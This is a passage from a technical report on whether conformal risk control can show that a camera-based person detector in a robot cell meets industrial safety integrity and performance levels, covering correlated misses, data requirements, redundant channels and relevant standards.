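| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The figures in years assume continuous operation. IEC 61508 also defines SIL 4, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, which has no counterpart among the performance levels. The chapter on IEC 61508 describes "frequency" as an odd word for such figures, since hardly any system runs for a hundred million hours.

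### Low demand and high demand

PFH applies only to safety functions in frequent or continuous use. The Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF describe a demand as a state or event that requires the safety function to respond, so each person who enters the robot cell's zone is a demand. A function is in low-demand mode if demands come at most once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The entry *mode of operation (SIL)* in Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, also limits low-demand mode to two demands per proof test. With five visitors an hour, or 43,800 a year, the cell is in high-demand mode.

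For low-demand functions, IEC 61508 limits the average probability of failure on demand, from 1–10% for SIL 1 down to 0.001–0.01% for SIL 4. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why the measure depends on how often the function is needed. A fault in a rarely used function may stay hidden for some time and does no harm until a demand arrives, so the relevant measure is the probability that the function is in a failed state at that moment. When demands are frequent, a failure can lead directly to a hazardous event, so the measure is how often the function fails.

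A miss rate of 5% falls within the low-demand range for SIL 1, but this does not justify claiming SIL 1 when demands are frequent. A function that fails on 10% of demands and faces one demand a year fails 0.1 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is close to the SIL 1 limit for high-demand mode. The two scales therefore roughly agree at the boundary between the modes. With five visitors an hour, the same function fails once every two hours on average. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, PFH is equivalent to the hazard rate in high-demand mode, so it rises in proportion to the number of visits.

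### Hardware failures and missed people

The usual PFH calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after an unpredictable number of operations. The new version of the method, which ISO published in March 2026, uses the number of channels, the diagnostics, the tests and the wear of parts. The requirements for software are in the main standard. IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, so a missed worker does not increase the calculated PFH.

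According to the chapter on IEC 61508, statistics can be used to judge software, though some engineers conclude otherwise. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but the input may arrive at random times, so the failures still have a rate. If the failures form a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at a constant average rate, the chapter equates that rate with PFH. In the cell, the network may miss a certain crouching posture every time, and the failure rate then depends on how often somebody crouches that way.

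It is therefore reasonable to express misses on the PFH scale, although a low PFH would not by itself qualify the cell for a performance level.

### Counting missed frames

The conversion uses these values for the cell:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Frame rate | 10 per second |
| Frames with a person in the zone | 2%, or 720 an hour |
| Encounters | 5 an hour |
| Average length of an encounter | 144 frames, or 14.4 seconds |
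| Consecutive misses that count as dangerous | 9 |

The engineer can influence the last value by moving the edge of the zone. If the controller must tolerate eight misses in a row, it may respond 0.8 seconds later than in the DGUV calculation. A person walks 1.28 metres in that time, so the edge has to move from 1.58 to 2.86 metres from the arm's reach.

In the simplest case, one person is always in view. The camera then delivers 36,000 occupied frames an hour, and a 5% bound on the miss rate limits the expected number of missed frames to 1,800. With 720 occupied frames an hour, the limit is 36. As with the frames of a single visitor earlier, the misses don't need to be independent for these limits to hold.

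Most of these misses may be harmless. To count the dangerous ones, we can divide the hour into 4,000 blocks of nine frames. Each completely missed block contains nine missed frames, so the expected number of such blocks is at most 1,800/9 = 200 an hour. The conformal bound alone gives no better limit, because the misses could all fall in completely missed blocks.

If the misses were independent, the probability of missing all nine frames in a block would be 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. Over 4,000 blocks, this gives about 8 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or 8 in a billion. A detector that overlooks one person in twenty would then reach the range of SIL 4. (Nine consecutive misses can also straddle two blocks. Counting every run of at least nine raises the figure to about 67 in a billion, in the range of SIL 3, while the limit without independence stays at 200.)

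### How misses follow one another

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models misses with a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the detector found it in the previous frame. Independent misses are a special case of this model. In one example from the paper, a laser-based detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three time steps and then found it again. It probably lost the car because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light.

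For the cell, let r be the probability that the detector misses a person again after a miss in the previous frame. If the overall miss rate is 5% and somebody is always present, the expected number of runs of at least nine misses is

1,800 × (1 − r) × r⁸ per hour.

The factor 1,800 × (1 − r) is the number of separate runs, and r⁸ is the probability that a run continues for at least eight more frames.

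| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | Average run of misses | Runs of nine or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 0.000000067 |
| 7% | 1.08 frames | 0.00000097 |
| 20% | 1.25 frames | 0.0037 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 3.5 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 77 |
| 99% | 100 frames | 17 |

Every row has the same miss rate per frame, so a detector from any row could meet the same conformal guarantee. Increasing r from 5% to 7% raises the dangerous failure rate from the middle of the PL e range to the upper limit of PL d. At 50%, the average run of misses lasts only two frames, but a dangerous run occurs about every 17 minutes. The dangerous failure rate falls at 99% because the misses form fewer, much longer runs. These last ten seconds on average, which is long enough for a person to walk up to the arm.

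*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects whose score drops in a single frame and is high again in the next. These short gaps would hardly affect a controller that tolerates eight misses. The crouching worker and the worker in a fire suit are different, because the cause of the miss persists as long as the posture or the clothing does.

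In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), simulations of a car following another vehicle suggest that the length of the gaps in detection affects collisions much more than the share of time in which the car detects the vehicle ahead. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle more of the time, but detection beyond about 75% of the time brought no further improvement.

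### The calculation at Fraunhofer IKS

Kurzidem and colleagues attempted a conversion of this kind for their own cell. They started from the goal that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker should be improbable, and derived a requirement that the network's miss rate be "sufficiently low". They took this to mean performance level (PL) b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is less demanding than the PL d or PL e that the decision tree gives for the example cell.

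Their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in the test described earlier, a rate of 25.18%. To reduce the effect of these misses, they propose combining the output of n consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, the detector misses a person in all of them with probability 0.2518ⁿ. This is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ for nine, which is below 10⁻⁵. They conclude that nine frames satisfy the requirement, provided the samples are statistically independent.

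The two numbers in this comparison have different units. The ninth power of 0.2518 is a probability per window of nine frames, while the PL b limit is a frequency per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues give no frame rate. At 10 frames per second with a person always present, an hour contains 4,000 windows, and the expected number of completely missed windows is

4,000 × 0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.016 per hour.

This is one dangerous failure every 61 hours, about 1,600 times the PL b limit. Even if misses in successive frames were independent, the windows would have to be 15 frames long to meet the limit. If people are in view only 2% of the time, the rate falls to about 0.0003 failures an hour, still more than 30 times the limit.

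A longer window would correct the arithmetic, but it would not make the independence assumption valid. Kurzidem and colleagues explain that independence here means having no systematic errors. But missing the crouching and half-hidden people in their cell is a systematic error, and a person can easily stay crouched or half-hidden for more than nine frames.

Suppose the network misses one visitor in 1,000 in every frame of the visit. With five visitors an hour, this produces 0.005 dangerous failures an hour, which is 500 times the PL b limit, and combining frames from the same visit does not reduce it. Such visitors would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a miss rate of 25%, so they would be hard to notice in the frame count.

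The 25% rate comes from a deliberately difficult test set and is probably too high for ordinary work. The calculation also leaves out the motion detection that Kurzidem and colleagues added as a fallback, and they plan to examine further remedies in the next phase. The calculation therefore doesn't show that their complete system is unsafe, but it doesn't support a PL b claim either.

Other work on learned components also assumes independence. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, treat a pedestrian detector's average precision of 90.2% as its probability of a correct detection. Assuming independent frames, they calculate that requiring at least two of three to agree raises this probability to 97.3%. If the three frames always succeed or fail together, it stays at 90.2%. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability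 Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the probability of an error on a random input as their basic measure, which they define by assuming that successive inputs are independent. This assumption would be a much better approximation if each input were a whole visit instead of a frame.

### From perception errors to crashes

Research on automated driving has gone further in linking missed frames to accidents. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, work through the case of a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a laser-based detector running at 10 frames per second. Their argument has five steps:

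1. A physical analysis with simulation shows that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash.
2. The tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame, gives up an object only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%.
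4. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, it is about 1 in 10,000.
5. With a stopped car at every intersection and 500 metres between intersections, the probability that a given frame ends in such a crash is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

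The final figure looks small enough for PL d, but it is also a probability per frame. Multiplied by 36,000 frames per hour, it becomes 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. The assumptions are cautious, since few drivers meet a stopped car at every intersection and 14 scattered misses do not always cause a crash.

The assumption of independence can understate the risk. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, these cars alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the whole calculation allows. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate formula for unusual cars but do not work one out. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later adopted the same case, including the nine misses that defeat the tracker and the five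 more that lead to a crash.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a shorter formula that multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. From recordings of German motorways, they estimate this probability at about 20%. To average one such collision per million hours, a car could make only about five serious perception errors per million hours.

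Oboril and colleagues then tested a laser-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three serious misses totaling 17 frames. They divided the 17 frames by the recording time to get 12.1 missed frames an hour (the paper gives the unit as "errors/second"), and from this estimated one collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the three separate misses instead would have given one collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their method treats one 500-frame miss the same as 100 five-frame misses, and plan to include duration in a later model.

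Their multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are unrelated. This seems doubtful for the robot cell, where a worker who crouches beside the arm to clear a jam is both harder to detect and closer to danger.

A third approach assigns an accident rate to each state of the system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) distinguishes hazards a car detects late from those it detects on time, and in one set of experiments doubles the accident rate after a late detection. Such a model can account for duration, but someone has to supply the rates. For the cell, that again means finding out how long the detector misses people at a time.

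### A loss for a whole encounter

Conformal risk control can avoid the question of dependence between frames if the engineer changes what counts as a loss. The loss for an encounter is 1 if it contains at least nine consecutive frames in which the person is in the zone and has no accepted box, and 0 otherwise. The calibration set then consists of K recorded encounters, and the rule selects the highest threshold for which

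(number of dangerous encounters + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ alpha.

This loss meets the theorem's conditions. Lowering the threshold can shorten a run of misses but not lengthen it, and a last setting that always stops the arm has zero loss if an encounter with a stopped arm counts as safe. The encounters must be exchangeable with the next one, but the frames within an encounter may depend on each other in any way.

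The encounter loss also distinguishes harmless gaps in detection from visitors who are never detected. A detector that misses everyone in every third frame has a frame miss rate of 33% but an encounter loss of zero, while one that misses 1 in 100 visitors entirely has an encounter loss of 1%.

The definition should follow what the controller does. If the arm restarts as soon as a box disappears, a gap late in the visit is as dangerous as one at the start. If the arm stays still until an operator releases it, only the time before the first detection matters. The engineer can run the recorded boxes through the controller's stopping logic and check whether the arm would have been moving when the person came within its reach. However, adding a tracker could break the monotonicity condition. At a lower threshold, the tracker might assign a worker's track to a false box on a jacket on a chair,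 and the controller would then place the worker at the chair instead of beside the arm.

Multiplying by the number of encounters gives the hourly rate:

expected dangerous encounters per hour ≤ encounters per hour × alpha.

Encounters may depend on each other here too, but the recorded ones must represent all visits equally. If the engineer picked one visit from each hour, quiet hours would have too much weight, and the crowded change of shift, when people hide each other from the camera, would have too little. The number of visits must also come from labelled video or another sensor, since the detector's own log leaves out the people it missed. If production changes and twice as many people enter, the hourly limit doubles even though the detector performs as before.

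With 999 recorded encounters and a budget of 1%, the rule allows nine dangerous encounters in the calibration set. At five encounters an hour, the bound is 0.05 dangerous failures an hour, or one every 20 hours. A frame-level budget of 1% would allow 7.2 missed frames an hour, and so up to 0.8 runs of nine misses. The encounter loss therefore gives a limit 16 times lower, without assuming independence. To state a limit of 1% for the one threshold in use with 95% confidence, the engineer could allow only four dangerous encounters.

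Not every dangerous encounter ends in an injury, because the arm may be elsewhere or the worker may step aside. The engineer can't simply reduce the rate for this, as the driving studies do when they count only crashes. In the decision tree that Hauke and colleagues describe, the chance of stepping aside has already lowered the cell's requirement from PL e to PL d, so using it again to lower the failure rate would count it twice.

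Under PL d, the cell may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At five encounters an hour, alpha must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous encounter in five million, even if the camera, the logic and the drive never fail.

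## How much data and how many false alarms a safety target would cost

The robot cell needs a budget of one dangerous encounter in five million. Published budgets for object detectors range from 1% to 20%, and even 1% is 50,000 times the cell's budget. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) also uses 1% in an example, for a network that labels every pixel of an image.

### Five million encounters

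Since the budget must be at least 1/(n+1), a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ requires at least 4,999,999 labelled encounters with no dangerous run of misses. The table gives the minimum for other limits, assuming five encounters an hour and no failures elsewhere in the safety function.

| Limit | Budget per encounter | Fewest calibration encounters | Recording time in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published budget, loose | 20% | 4 | 48 minutes |
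| Published budget, strict | 1% | 99 | 20 hours |
| PL b | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 11 years |
| PL d | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million | 114 years |
| PL e | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million | 1,140 years |

For the performance levels, the recording time doesn't depend on how busy the cell is. A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours always requires about a million hours of recording. With six encounters an hour, the miss rate allowed for PL d would fall to 1.7 in ten million and the minimum number of encounters would rise to six million, but they would also arrive faster.

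A supplier could pool recordings from 500 cells and collect five million encounters in 83 days, although the guarantee would then apply to a randomly chosen cell. Someone would also have to watch the recordings, which at 14.4 seconds per encounter come to 20,000 hours of video, or about twelve years of work for one person. The labels would have to be almost perfect, because the minimum calibration set allows no misses, and one jacket labelled as a person could lower the threshold everywhere. To tolerate one dangerous encounter in the calibration set, the supplier would need ten million encounters in total.

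The hardest of the five million encounters would set the threshold, probably so low that the arm would rarely run. In the road tests at night, a budget of 20% already produced up to 117 false alarms per image.

### The price of a guarantee with too little data

A cleverer rule might seem able to manage with fewer examples. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on this (Proposition 2). If a warning system has T dangerous calibration examples and guarantees a miss rate of at most epsilon, its false-alarm rate is at least

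1 − (1 + T) × epsilon.

The false-alarm rate here is the share of safe cases that trigger a warning. The result covers systems that use only the order of the safety scores and assume nothing about their distribution.

With 10,000 dangerous examples and a miss-rate limit of one in a million, the false-alarm rate is at least 99%. By the rank argument, a new dangerous case is equally likely to take any of 10,001 places among the old ones. If the system gives no warning for even one of those places, it misses about one dangerous case in 10,000, which is 100 times too many. It can meet the limit only by choosing at random to warn 99 times out of 100, regardless of the score. For the cell's stricter budget, 10,000 recorded encounters would give a false-alarm rate of at least 99.8%.

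Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for every kind of rule. This is true to within a factor of about three, for the following reason. Suppose one dangerous case in 10,001 looks identical to a safe one. A set of 10,000 dangerous examples has a 37% chance of containing no such case. In that event, the system cannot learn about these cases and will stay silent for them as often as it does for safe ones. To keep the resulting misses below one in a million, it may stay silent in at most 2.7% of safe cases.

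A detector can be better than its guarantee. A network might miss only one visitor in ten million and hardly ever raise a false alarm, but no one could guarantee that from 10,000 examples without further assumptions.

### Conformal calibration and ordinary testing

Luo and colleagues say a main advantage of their method is that it needs only about 1/epsilon dangerous examples, whereas standard statistical learning needs a number proportional to 1/epsilon². A survey, *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), repeats the comparison.

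The squared figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the detector misses nobody, using this inequality to show a miss rate below epsilon with confidence 1 − delta takes at least ln(1/delta)/(2 × epsilon²) examples. Luo and colleagues call this the tightest possible bound up to constants. That is true for miss rates near one half, where the results vary most, but not for rates near zero.

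When misses are rare, the exact binomial bound that Coppola and Mazo recommend is far tighter. A detector with a true miss rate of epsilon would miss none of M independent examples with probability (1 − epsilon)ᴹ. This probability falls to 5% when M is about 3/epsilon.

| Limit on the miss rate | Conformal minimum | Exact binomial, no misses, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, no misses, 95% confidence |
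|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 2 in ten million | 5 million | 15 million | 37 trillion |

Conformal calibration therefore needs a third as many encounters as a good conventional test, however strict the limit, but the engineer gives up the confidence level. A threshold calibrated on the minimum number of encounters has about a 37% chance of a true miss rate above the budget. Kladny and colleagues are right that a confidence level requires a very large data set at a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷, where one cell would take 342 years to collect the 15 million encounters needed.

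Farid, Snyder and colleagues (*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, 2022) also object that the method of Luo and colleagues gives only a marginal guarantee, and that a version with a confidence level is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. Choosing one threshold is such a setting, since the binomial calculation takes a single line. Their own method trains a failure predictor by minimising a bound on its errors, and has a correction similar to Hoeffding's. In the most favourable case, it would need about 1,500 recorded runs to guarantee an error rate of 5%.

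Engineers can also concentrate tests where the risk is greatest. Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, divide the operating conditions of an automated car into small areas, distribute the tests among them by risk and relate the required coverage and confidence to SILs. This should reveal weaknesses sooner, but separate guarantees for each area do not reduce the minimum amount of data. If 5% of the cell's visitors crouch and the engineer calibrates separately for them and for everyone else, the total rises from 5 million encounters to at least 7.2 million. Dividing the conditions saves data only if the engineer can leave some out because a miss there is harmless.

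### High safety levels on ImageNet

The difficulty also appears in image classification, where data are much easier to obtain. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) applied conformal prediction to state-of-the-art networks on ImageNet. They concluded that it failed to provide the strong guarantees that safety-critical applications require. They worked at Fraunhofer IKS, the institute behind the prototype robot cell.

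They explain the result through top-k accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's k highest-ranked classes. If a conformal method never returns more than the five highest-ranked classes, its list cannot contain the right class more often than the top-5 accuracy. If that accuracy is 95%, a 99.9% guarantee requires longer lists for some images. Calibration cannot change this because it does not alter the ranking.

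*Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang et al., 2024) shows how quickly the lists grow even at loose limits. When the allowed error rate on ImageNet was lowered from 10% to 5%, the average list grew from 21 to 45 classes with the oldest of three methods, and from 3.0 to 7.6 with the paper's own method, which produced the shortest lists. If every further halving of the error rate multiplied the list length by the same factor, the paper's method would list all 1,000 classes at a limit of about 0.13%. That extrapolation is crude, but 0.13% is still thousands of times looser than the cell's budget.

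### Extrapolating beyond the data

Statisticians can estimate risks smaller than 1/n from n observations. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the most extreme calibration scores and uses it to place the threshold beyond the most extreme one observed. In the paper's main application, river flow forecasting, the ordinary conformal interval becomes infinitely wide when alpha is below 1/(n+1), while the interval from this method stays finite.

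A fitted curve can underestimate the risk, so they prefer a cautious version that uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. They prove that this keeps the error rate within alpha if the interval is valid. One natural choice is to split alpha equally between the interval and the tail beyond it. For the cell, the interval would then have to be right in all but one case in ten million, which nobody could check. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions.

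Those assumptions are more plausible for a river than for a person detector. River levels vary continuously, so ordinary floods provide some information about extreme ones. But a detector may return no box at all for a visitor in an unusual suit, even if other people's scores vary smoothly. If one visitor in 1,000 is like this, there is a 37% chance that a recording of 999 encounters includes none of them, in which case the fitted curve would not account for them.

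### Sharing the target between channels

The main reply to these figures is that no single detector has to meet the whole target. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this idea to driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They assume that the system may overlook an obstacle on the track at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. The calculation, done mainly at the University of Bremen, has four steps:

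1. One channel analyses camera images with a neural network, and a second uses conventional image processing. Each misses 4% of obstacles. (Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that neither technique currently gets below 2%.)
2. The two channels form a module, which reports an obstacle if either channel does. If they fail independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16%.
3. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If the modules are also independent, all three miss an obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
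4. An obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, so the hazard rate is 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is nearly 300 times better than the limit. (For a single module the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final figure is unaffected.)

Conformal calibration would suit such a design well, because a 4% limit on the miss rate requires only 24 calibration examples per channel. In the robot cell, five independent channels that each miss 4% of encounters would together have 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is within PL d.

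More channels also mean more false alarms. If each of six channels raises an independent false alarm in 1% of safe cases, the train brakes needlessly in about 6% of them. The Bremen model doesn't count this needless braking because it includes only situations with an obstacle or degraded images.

### Do the channels fail independently?

The multiplication is valid only if a miss in one channel does not make a miss in the others more likely. Suppose 5% of the cell's visitors crouch, and each of six channels misses 60% of them but only about 1% of everyone else, so that each channel's overall miss rate is about 4%. Suppose also that the channels fail independently for any given posture.

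Two channels both miss the same visitor in 1.8% of encounters, 11 times the product of their miss rates. All six miss the same visitor in 0.23% of encounters, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives four in a billion. At five encounters an hour, the system would fail dangerously about every 86 hours. Separate cameras, processors and training data will not prevent this if the same people are hard for all the channels to detect.

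Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a statistical test of the two channels in a module. Both channels process the same images, and an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test, a standard check for association, then compares the two sets of pixels. If the test shows a dependence, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

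This is weak evidence about whether two channels miss the same objects. They could rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object in poor light. Two good detectors would probably both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test might also reject a pair whose errors are unrelated. Failing to find a dependence does not prove that there is none, especially in a small sample.

Counting shared misses is more direct, and it is practical for two channels. Among 10,000 obstacles, independent channels would share about 16 misses, while those in the crouching example would share about 180. Six independent channels would be expected to share only 0.00004 misses, so even one shared miss would refute independence, but finding none would prove little. To meet the train's limit, all six channels together may miss no more than one obstacle in 830,000. Showing this with 95% confidence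 would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss. Redundancy makes each channel easy to test, but testing the whole system still takes millions of examples unless there is other reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

Using different kinds of sensor could provide part of that reason, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar. Lidar does not depend on the contrast between a worker's overalls and the floor, so it should share fewer misses with a camera than a second camera would, although a carton can still hide a worker from both.

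Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. For the learned component they would use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for systematic errors from machine learning. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues extend the analysis and judge that driverless freight and metro trains could be certified this way. They exclude high-speed passenger trains because obstacle detection is not reliable enough above 120 km/h.

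The Bremen researchers also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the network never recognises. It sorts images into classes by how the network processes them and draws random images until every known class has appeared. The engineers then calculate how many more images they must draw to find an unknown class of a given frequency. If that class makes up one image in five million, a random sample needs about 15 million images to include it with 95% probability, the same number as in the binomial test.

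### What simulation can add

A simulator could generate five million encounters without anyone entering the cell. But if the engineer calibrates on them, the guarantee covers only the next simulated encounter. The total-variation bound would extend it to the real cell only if the simulated and real distributions differed by no more than about one part in ten million. Checking the simulated miss rate against reality at that level would take as many real encounters as the simulation was supposed to replace.

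In Luo and colleagues' method, the forecasts also come from a simulator, but the guarantee comes from real outcomes. A more accurate simulator reduces false alarms but not the minimum number of real examples needed. Altered copies of real recordings don't reduce that minimum either, because a darkened video of a worker still shows the same worker.

Developers of driver assistance systems face a similar problem with test drives. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for reducing the distance that such systems must cover on real roads. Several methods showed promise, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing.

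Simulation is more useful for finding faults. An engineer can place a figure under the arm, dress it in unusual clothing and hide it behind every carton, including in situations too dangerous to stage with volunteers. The resulting images can help train the detector, and the engineer can run simulated misses through the stopping logic to see which ones let a person reach a moving arm. Simulation can also expose weaknesses that the channels share. If all six miss the same crouching figure in 1,000 simulated scenes, the engineer has good reason to distrust the assumption that they fail independently. Finding no such misses doesn't rule out a shared weakness in the real cell that nobody thought to simulate.

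## What a conformal bound can contribute to a safety case

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Dong and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. In the robot cell, the top claim might be that the arm is very unlikely to hit anyone. One argument for it is that the controller stops the arm in time when somebody enters the zone, and the evidence includes measured stopping distances, tests of the wiring and the detector's miss rate. No single cell can record the five million encounters needed to support a claim of PL d. But a safety case also contains less demanding claims, and a bound of 1% or 5% may support some of them.

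Dong and colleagues argue that learned components make probabilistic claims necessary, because their errors look random from the outside. They would also require any miss-rate estimate to reflect how people will actually use the system, and to include evidence that small changes to an image leave the result unchanged. Conformal calibration on images from the cell can meet the first condition but not the second.

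### What current documents require

The most relevant document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, and it does not mention conformal methods. The British standards catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026, and India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

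TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence. For a network that detects people, it recommends a large test database, sized according to the target failure rate and the confidence interval. It states that testing gives only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval is valid only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. This condition is a looser version of exchangeability. An assessor who follows this guidance would probably expect a calibration-conditional guarantee, because the marginal guarantee from conformal risk control has no confidence level. TR 5469 does not specify an acceptable miss rate, and a note warns that metrics are only one aspect of a safety assessment.

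TR 5469 gives an example similar to the robot cell, a driverless warehouse truck that uses a neural network to estimate distances from camera images and stops when something is too near. TR 5469 places this network in the middle of three classes, the class for technology that existing safety standards do not fully cover but for which suitable additional methods exist. The evidence it lists includes performance figures for single images and for whole sequences. A bound on dangerous encounters would be a sequence-level figure.

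The TS 22440 series of technical specifications, which has the same title, is meant to add requirements. Part 1 describes rules for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a draft in the spring. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

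Because the machinery standards give little guidance on learned components, Kurzidem and colleagues took their procedure from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. Developers define the safety requirements, collect data, choose a network, measure its performance and correct its weaknesses. They repeat these steps until the evidence is sufficient for a safety argument, and keep reviewing that argument once the system is in use. Kurzidem and colleagues also list ISO 10218-1, the robot safety standard revised in 2025, among the documents relevant to their cell. In describing these standards, they mention neither conformal methods nor a generally acceptable miss rate.

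### Claiming a performance level

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for sensors that protect people, comes closest to asking for the kind of number that a conformal method provides. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe its central formula. The sensor must give a safe output with a probability P that satisfies

P > 1 − L/D,

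where L is the highest permitted PFH and D is the number of demands per hour. For PL d and five encounters an hour, L/D is 10⁻⁶/5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, the same budget per encounter as before. The specification also defines performance classes from A to F. Class E, which corresponds to SIL 3, allows an unsafe output in 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of cases. The formula gives this value for four demands an hour.

A safety document therefore already converts the hourly limit into a probability per demand, and conformal risk control can bound that probability for any network. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) similarly treat the errors of a learned component as random failures that use up part of the failure budget. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses safety systems.

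In their example, a function with rare demands must meet SIL 1, so it may fail on at most 10% of demands. They allocate half of this to the hardware and half to the classifier. They then split the classifier's 5% into 2.5% for wrong classifications and 2.5% for the chance that the estimates behind that figure are wrong. Conformal risk control would cover both with a single 5% budget, because its guarantee averages over the random choice of calibration data. The minimum would be 19 labelled examples.

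When demands are frequent, this would take too much data even for PL b, and a low miss rate would not replace the standards' rules for systematic faults. Morikawa and Matsubara need far fewer data in their example, a network that measures distance, because they assume that its errors follow a normal distribution. Class E then requires the tolerance to be about 5.6 standard deviations on either side, and a few hundred measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation fairly well. The claim about one error in 40 million therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. When a detector misses a person, it draws no box, so there is no measurement error to which such a distribution could apply.

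The same specification may explain why Kurzidem and colleagues compared a probability for nine frames with an hourly limit. Class B allows an unsafe output in 10⁻⁵ of demands. If the arm stays still after the first detection, and the detector has to find a person within nine frames, their figure of 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ is a probability per demand and meets Class B. But they state the limit as failures per hour, and the calculation still assumes that the frames are independent.

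### A rule for choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control calculates the threshold instead of using an arbitrary value such as 0.5, and an assessor can repeat the calculation from the saved boxes, the labels, the definition of a miss and the budget. This suits TR 5469, which places acceptance criteria, including numerical thresholds, inside an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

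The rule only moves the arbitrary choice from the threshold to the budget, since nothing in the cell's risk assessment leads to 5%. But a budget, unlike a score of 0.277, has a meaning that a production manager and a safety engineer can argue about. They can look at the false alarms for several budgets on a separate set of images and commit to one before calibration starts.

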